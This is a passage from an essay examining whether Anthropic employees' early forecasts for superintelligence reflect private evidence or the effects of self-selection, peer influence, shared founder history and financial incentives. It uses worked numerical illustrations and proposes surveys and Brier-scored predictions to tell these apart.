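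The narrowing also began before METR published anything about the acceleration. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, followed prominent forecasters and found that most of them, including Kokotajlo, the Metaculus community and Dario Amodei, moved their AGI dates later between 2025 and early 2026. Everyone who changed their dates again between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Amodei's dates moved later along with the outsiders', which suggests that insiders and outsiders were reacting to the same released models and public test results.

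Some of the information about Anthropic was public before November too. Mowshowitz points out that the company's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks before METR's assessment, had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. An outsider who trusted the company's figures could have changed their forecast then. Many waited for METR, which suggests that they needed someone other than Anthropic to vouch for the evidence.

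Erdil still gave around 20% three weeks after METR's report. He works at a frontier laboratory and presumably sees some of its unpublished results, so seeing such results doesn't lead everyone to forecast an early date. The expert panel gave its median of 2050 in June, five months before the report, and Metaculus users gave theirs in February. Neither figure can show whether METR's findings have persuaded people who didn't already expect AI to advance quickly.

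## How a self-selected workforce shapes the views

Anthropic's staff applied to a company that openly expects rapid progress, passed interviews with people who already worked there, and stayed. If people who expect superintelligence soon are more likely to apply, be hired and stay, most of the staff could hold that view without having learned anything inside the company. Colleagues can also persuade one another, and a person's pay and standing can depend on an idea being true. Any of these could lead people to agree on early dates without judging the question independently.

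### Founders who already agreed

In STVP's *Helpful Honest Harmless AI* (2024), the transcript of a Stanford talk, company president Daniela Amodei recalls that seven people left OpenAI together and co-founded Anthropic. Her brother Dario told Fortune (2023) that the group held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues did. They believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit, and that developers also had to work on safety because scaling alone was not enough. Someone who sees almost no limit to scaling will usually expect very capable AI sooner than someone who thinks it will stall, so the group formed partly around a view that its members still share.

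Leaving OpenAI also separated them from people who thought differently. In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, Mann recalls Sam Altman saying that OpenAI had three "tribes" (safety, research and start-up business) that needed to keep each other in check. Mann describes the people who left as "basically the leads of all safety teams at OpenAI".

The founders also had long personal ties, some going back more than ten years, which they discuss in Anthropic's recorded conversation *Building Anthropic*. Dario Amodei persuaded Kaplan of his view of AI models by repeatedly showing him what they could do, and Kaplan later helped recruit Sam McCandlish. Clark, then a journalist, used to print out research papers, including Amodei's, to read at home. Kaplan and Clark had therefore both absorbed some of Amodei's thinking years before they gave their own forecasts.

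Several of the founders had worked together on GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws. Amodei had started the scaling work within OpenAI's safety team, partly because good forecasts of AI progress would help people take safety seriously. If the scaling trends are misleading, the founders will probably all be wrong in the same direction.

The founders did not agree about everything. The one in charge of computing said he had not at first expected progress to be so fast and had changed his mind over time. Another was reluctant to leave OpenAI, doubted that the world needed another AI laboratory, and argued for a nonprofit. A third compared their early position to that of the physicist Enrico Fermi, who doubted that an atomic bomb would work but thought the possibility worth investigating. People can join such a project because success would matter enormously, even if they think it will probably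 fail. The founders' accounts are good evidence that they shared beliefs about scaling and safety, but don't show when each of them, in 2021, expected advanced AI to arrive.

### Hiring for the mission

People can read Anthropic's view of the future before they apply to work there. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* argues that there is enough evidence to prepare seriously for rapid progress leading to transformative AI. It also admits that almost everyone who has made such a claim about their own work has been wrong, "often laughably so". A researcher who finds the argument far-fetched has less reason to apply.

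Anthropic then selects among the people who apply. In *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), an article by the venture capital firm SignalFire, Anthropic recruiter Nick Lewis said that every candidate for every job has a culture interview. He said the company was comfortable turning away even top-tier people who didn't "resonate deeply" with its mission. It also wanted people who were excited to work with AI, not merely willing. About 88% of the people offered technical jobs accepted, so most of the sorting happens before an offer, when people decide whether to apply and the company decides whom to hire.

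None of this shows that Anthropic selects for people who expect superintelligence soon. Lewis didn't mention asking candidates about timing, and someone who expects it in 2050 could still care deeply about making it safe. He also had a reason to emphasise the mission, since the article was good publicity for a company that was hiring.

Some people join partly for the money. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that current and former DeepMind staff named shares in companies about to go public, including Anthropic, as one reason colleagues leave. This motive could strengthen the selection for belief rather than weaken it. A researcher who expects AI to do most office work by 2029 should value Anthropic's shares more highly than a colleague who expects that in 2045, and so find the same offer more attractive.

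### Illustration: from 20% to 71%

An example with invented numbers shows how strong these effects could be. Suppose 1,000 researchers could work at Anthropic, and 200 of them expect superintelligence before 2030. Of those 200, 10% join, compared with 2% of the other 800. Later, half of the hires from the larger group leave, while all the hires who expect superintelligence before 2030 stay.

| | Expect superintelligence before 2030 | Don't | Share with early dates |
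|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Join the company | 20 | 16 | 56% |
| Still there later | 20 | 8 | 71% |

A view held by one researcher in five has become the view of seven employees in ten, though nobody has changed their mind. In general, if a fraction *p* of researchers hold a belief and are *k* times as likely as the rest to end up on the staff, their share of the staff is:

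share = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Here *p* is 0.2. Being five times as likely to join makes *k* 5, and being twice as likely to stay doubles it to 10. Nobody appears to have measured *k* for Anthropic, so the example shows only that selection could produce a large majority.

### Few people leave

The available figures suggest that departures have less effect than the example assumes. SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Suppose 56% of a group of recruits forecast early dates, and 20% of the group leave within two years. Even if all of those who left came from the other 44%, the share forecasting early dates would rise only to 70%. The true effect must be smaller, because some people who forecast early dates also leave, as Coxon did.

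More recent data point the same way. Nolan reports an analysis by the data company Zeki, which found that 22 researchers and engineers joined Anthropic in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has also grown by about 152% a year since 2022. At those rates, a company that started the year with 100 researchers would hire about 159 and lose about seven. About 60% of its researchers at the end of the year would be new, so the group's views would depend mainly on who had joined recently.

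Both firms relied on public information, such as LinkedIn profiles, which doesn't show why people left or when they expected superintelligence. A low departure rate also doesn't rule out strong selection, because the rate excludes sceptics who never applied.

### Colleagues and shared drafts

New employees hear about early dates for advanced AI almost immediately. Mann said someone in an onboarding class had asked why Anthropic hired them if AI was going to replace everyone. He answered that the next couple of years were critical and that AI could not yet replace people completely.

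The founders also prize unity. In their recorded conversation, one of them said that staff who don't share the company's safety values come into conflict with its safety policy, and "either have to learn to get with the program or it doesn't work out". He was talking about safety rules, not forecasts, but in a company that values agreement this much, an employee who doesn't expect superintelligence until 2060 might keep quiet about it.

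Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. Before he started, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he worried the company might be something of an echo chamber, and noted that people easily absorb the views around them. He had already published many of his own views on AI, and planned to stay in touch with people who held different ones. But he wouldn't promise to resist everything that might move his views closer to his colleagues', because they might be right. If his views do move closer, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether he has learned something or conformed.

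Carlsmith's case is also evidence that views at Anthropic are not completely uniform. He thought he was substantially more worried about AI escaping human control than the typical person there, and the company hired him anyway. But his disagreement was about danger, and he gave no date for superintelligence. Lewis also said that Anthropic holds regular question sessions with leaders and has anonymous forums for criticism.

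Colleagues can influence a forecast before anyone else sees it. At the end of his May essay, Clark thanked eight people for their feedback, including Marina Favaro, who wrote Anthropic's June paper on self-improvement with him, and Holden Karnofsky, whose essay series "Most Important Century" drew on research by Carlsmith's former team at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Clark didn't describe their feedback, so they may have talked him out of a higher number or disagreed with the one he published.

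This network extends well beyond Anthropic. Carlsmith recalls that his old team summed up the ideas it was investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Its work included reports by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who have since assessed Anthropic's acceleration while working at METR and Forethought respectively. Clark's essay also cites Cotra's forecast of how long a task AI would be able to complete by the end of 2026. This doesn't make their assessments wrong, but Cotra and Davidson had already worked on the ideas they are judging. Zeki found that a quarter of those who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, so even rival laboratories may agree partly because they have employed the same people.

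### Illustration: seven founders, about one independent forecaster

Statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost when people's errors are related. If *n* forecasters are equally reliable, and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, their average is as informative as that of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Seven forecasters count as seven independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated, so that one person's error doesn't help predict another's. As the correlation rises to one, where they always make the same error, the count falls to one. If the errors of Anthropic's seven co-founders had a correlation of 0.8, the co-founders would count as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent forecasters.

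Adding more people like them would barely raise the total. An eighth person would add less than 0.01, and even a thousand would not bring it above 1.25. One equally reliable outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add 1.0.

The 0.8 correlation is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The seven would count as 1.75 independent forecasters with a correlation of 0.5, and about 3.2 with a correlation of 0.2. The calculation also makes the company's case look stronger than it is, because several of the seven have not published a date.

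The formula uses the correlation between the founders' errors, not how closely their forecasts agree. Forecasters can agree because they are all right, just as seven accurate thermometers in the same room will. The founders' shared friendships, research and beliefs about scaling are reasons to think their errors would be correlated, but nobody can calculate the correlation until the events they forecast have happened or failed to happen.

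### Money and status

Early dates are also good for business. If investors discount future profits by 10% a year, profits that start in 2028 are worth about five times as much today as the same profits starting in 2045. In notes on Anthropic's *Core Views*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak objected that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders or employees, who he thought would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate".

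According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, each co-founder holds about 240 million shares, and the public offering could double the shares' value. Mowshowitz estimates from Anthropic's share filing that the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand. If AI progress slowed for a decade, Anthropic might struggle to pay.

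Status could shape these views as much as money does. Mann said colleagues turned down huge offers from Meta because there they could at best make money, while at Anthropic they could affect the future of humanity. Their refusals are evidence against simple greed, but someone whose work feels important because they believe superintelligence is close would lose much of that feeling by concluding that it is 30 years away.

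The founders can answer that they held these beliefs before there was money to be made from them. Clark tried to interest editors in charts of AI progress in 2014. When he left journalism for AI two years later, people told him he was making the worst mistake of his life. He and other founders joined OpenAI while it was a small nonprofit. Mann says that when GPT-2 came out in 2019, he saw how AI would reach general intelligence. Money can't explain why the founders first held these beliefs, though it can make people slower to give them up.

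They can also point to the pledge by all seven founders to give away 80% of their wealth. This weakens the charge that the founders want to enrich themselves, but each would still keep about $2.8 billion at the current valuation. They would also still have a reason to want a high share price, since it would let them give more to charity. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that financial figures shown to prospective investors suggested that nonprofits would receive enormous sums. The founders' pledge doesn't bind the company's thousands of other employees.

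Forecasting early dates also has a commercial cost. A company that expects its technology to start improving itself within two years, and warns that people could lose control of it, gives governments a strong reason to restrict that technology. Amodei has asked for the government to have the power to stop Anthropic from training its next model. Such a restriction would not help Anthropic in the way that regulation sometimes helps established companies, by protecting them from new competitors.

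When his interviewer raised the charge that Anthropic frightens people to get attention, Mann replied that the company had passed up better ways to get it. It had built a consumer product that let Claude operate a person's computer, but released the technology only to developers because it couldn't make the consumer version safe enough. This is some evidence of restraint in releasing products, but it has little bearing on whether the company's forecast dates are right.

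Someone with a financial stake in Anthropic would like investors to believe that powerful AI is coming soon and will be safe. In *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* (2025), a critic guesses that the company's staff have biased reasons for thinking the danger is low. Mowshowitz found that the share filing played down the danger while making self-improvement the core of the business plan. Both observations fit that incentive. Employees who publicly say that AI could kill everyone are speaking against their financial interest, which is a good sign that they are sincere, though sincere people can still be biased without knowing it. The early dates they give alongside those warnings are not against their interest.

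### What selection doesn't show

Suppose 70% of Anthropic's staff would expect superintelligence before 2030 whether or not it was coming, because of who works there. The 70% would be no evidence either way. An outsider who put the chance at 25% before hearing about the staff should keep it there. A biased sample doesn't make the opposite view more likely, so the selection is no reason to expect a later date, though some critics treat it as one. The selection also doesn't affect the other evidence, including Clark's benchmarks and METR's measurements.

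Self-selection also shifts the views of outsiders. If people who forecast early dates leave universities for AI companies, those who stay will forecast later dates on average. This effect is much smaller than the one on company staff because the group outside is much larger. In the example with 1,000 researchers, the share of outsiders with early dates falls only from 20% to just under 19%. The drop would be larger if several large companies recruited in the same way.

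The founders might also have come together because they were right about scaling. They bet on it when many researchers thought it naive, and by 2023 Amodei could say the idea had become much more widely accepted. If the same judgement led them to the dates they now forecast, selecting for early believers also selected for good forecasters. This is a serious argument, but it rests largely on one very successful bet, and many other groups have had strong and unusual beliefs about technology that proved wrong, which rarely end up running famous companies.

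One co-founder said he had learned from that success that apparent consensus can be "herding behavior masquerading as maturity and sophistication", and that people should back their own view even if they are right only half the time. That is sensible advice for someone starting a company, since one correct bet can pay for several failures. The same habit is less reassuring in a forecaster, because someone who has learned to ignore the consensus will be slow to notice when it is right.

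Some selection works in the opposite direction, because people who expect superintelligence soon may refuse to help build it. Carlsmith sets out their reasons at length. They may think that Anthropic speeds up a dangerous race, that campaigning for limits on AI works better from outside, or that too many safety researchers already work in one place. If, in the example, half of the people with early dates who would otherwise have joined refused for such reasons, people with early dates would be only two and a half times as likely to join as the others, and would make up 38% of recruits instead of 56%. Others with early dates join and then resign in alarm, so the staff who remain could have later dates than the people who worry most about AI.

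### Telling selection from knowledge

Anthropic could find out how much of the agreement comes from selection by asking recruits for their forecasts on their first day and every six months afterward. Suppose recruits gave a median date of 2029 on arrival and 2028 a year later, while similar researchers elsewhere said 2035 both times. Six years of the final seven-year gap would then have existed before the recruits saw anything confidential. If recruits instead arrived with a median of 2035 and moved to 2028, selection could not explain the change.

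Employees might still have changed their forecasts because of their colleagues rather than evidence. To find out, Anthropic could compare employees who use unreleased models and see research results with employees in the same offices who don't. If only those with access changed their forecasts, private evidence would be the more likely cause. If those without access, such as lawyers and accountants, changed theirs just as much, conversation with colleagues would be a better explanation, unless they had also heard about the results. Anthropic could also compare employees with the roughly 12% of people who turn down its technical job offers, because they passed the same interviews but never saw the internal evidence.

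An anonymous survey that asked all staff for the probabilities of clearly defined events by particular years would show how much they agree, and whether they give later dates when their managers can't see the answers. Anonymity would remove the pressure to conform, but the sample would still be self-selected, since everyone in it chose to work at Anthropic. Including former employees would help show whether people who expect advanced AI later are more likely to leave.

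Anthropic doesn't appear to have published results from any such exercise. It could also have staff make predictions about the next six or twelve months and publish their scores alongside those of outsiders. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as one if the event occurred and zero if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

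Suppose five of ten predictions come true. An optimist who gave all ten an 80% chance would score 0.34 on average, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Someone with inside knowledge might give 80% to the five that happened and 20% to the five that didn't, and would score 0.04. If all ten came true, the optimist would also score 0.04, so the questions need to include developments that may well not happen. Staff would also have to make their predictions before the company announced its results, and outsiders would need to choose at least some of the questions so that staff couldn't pick only those they expected to get right.
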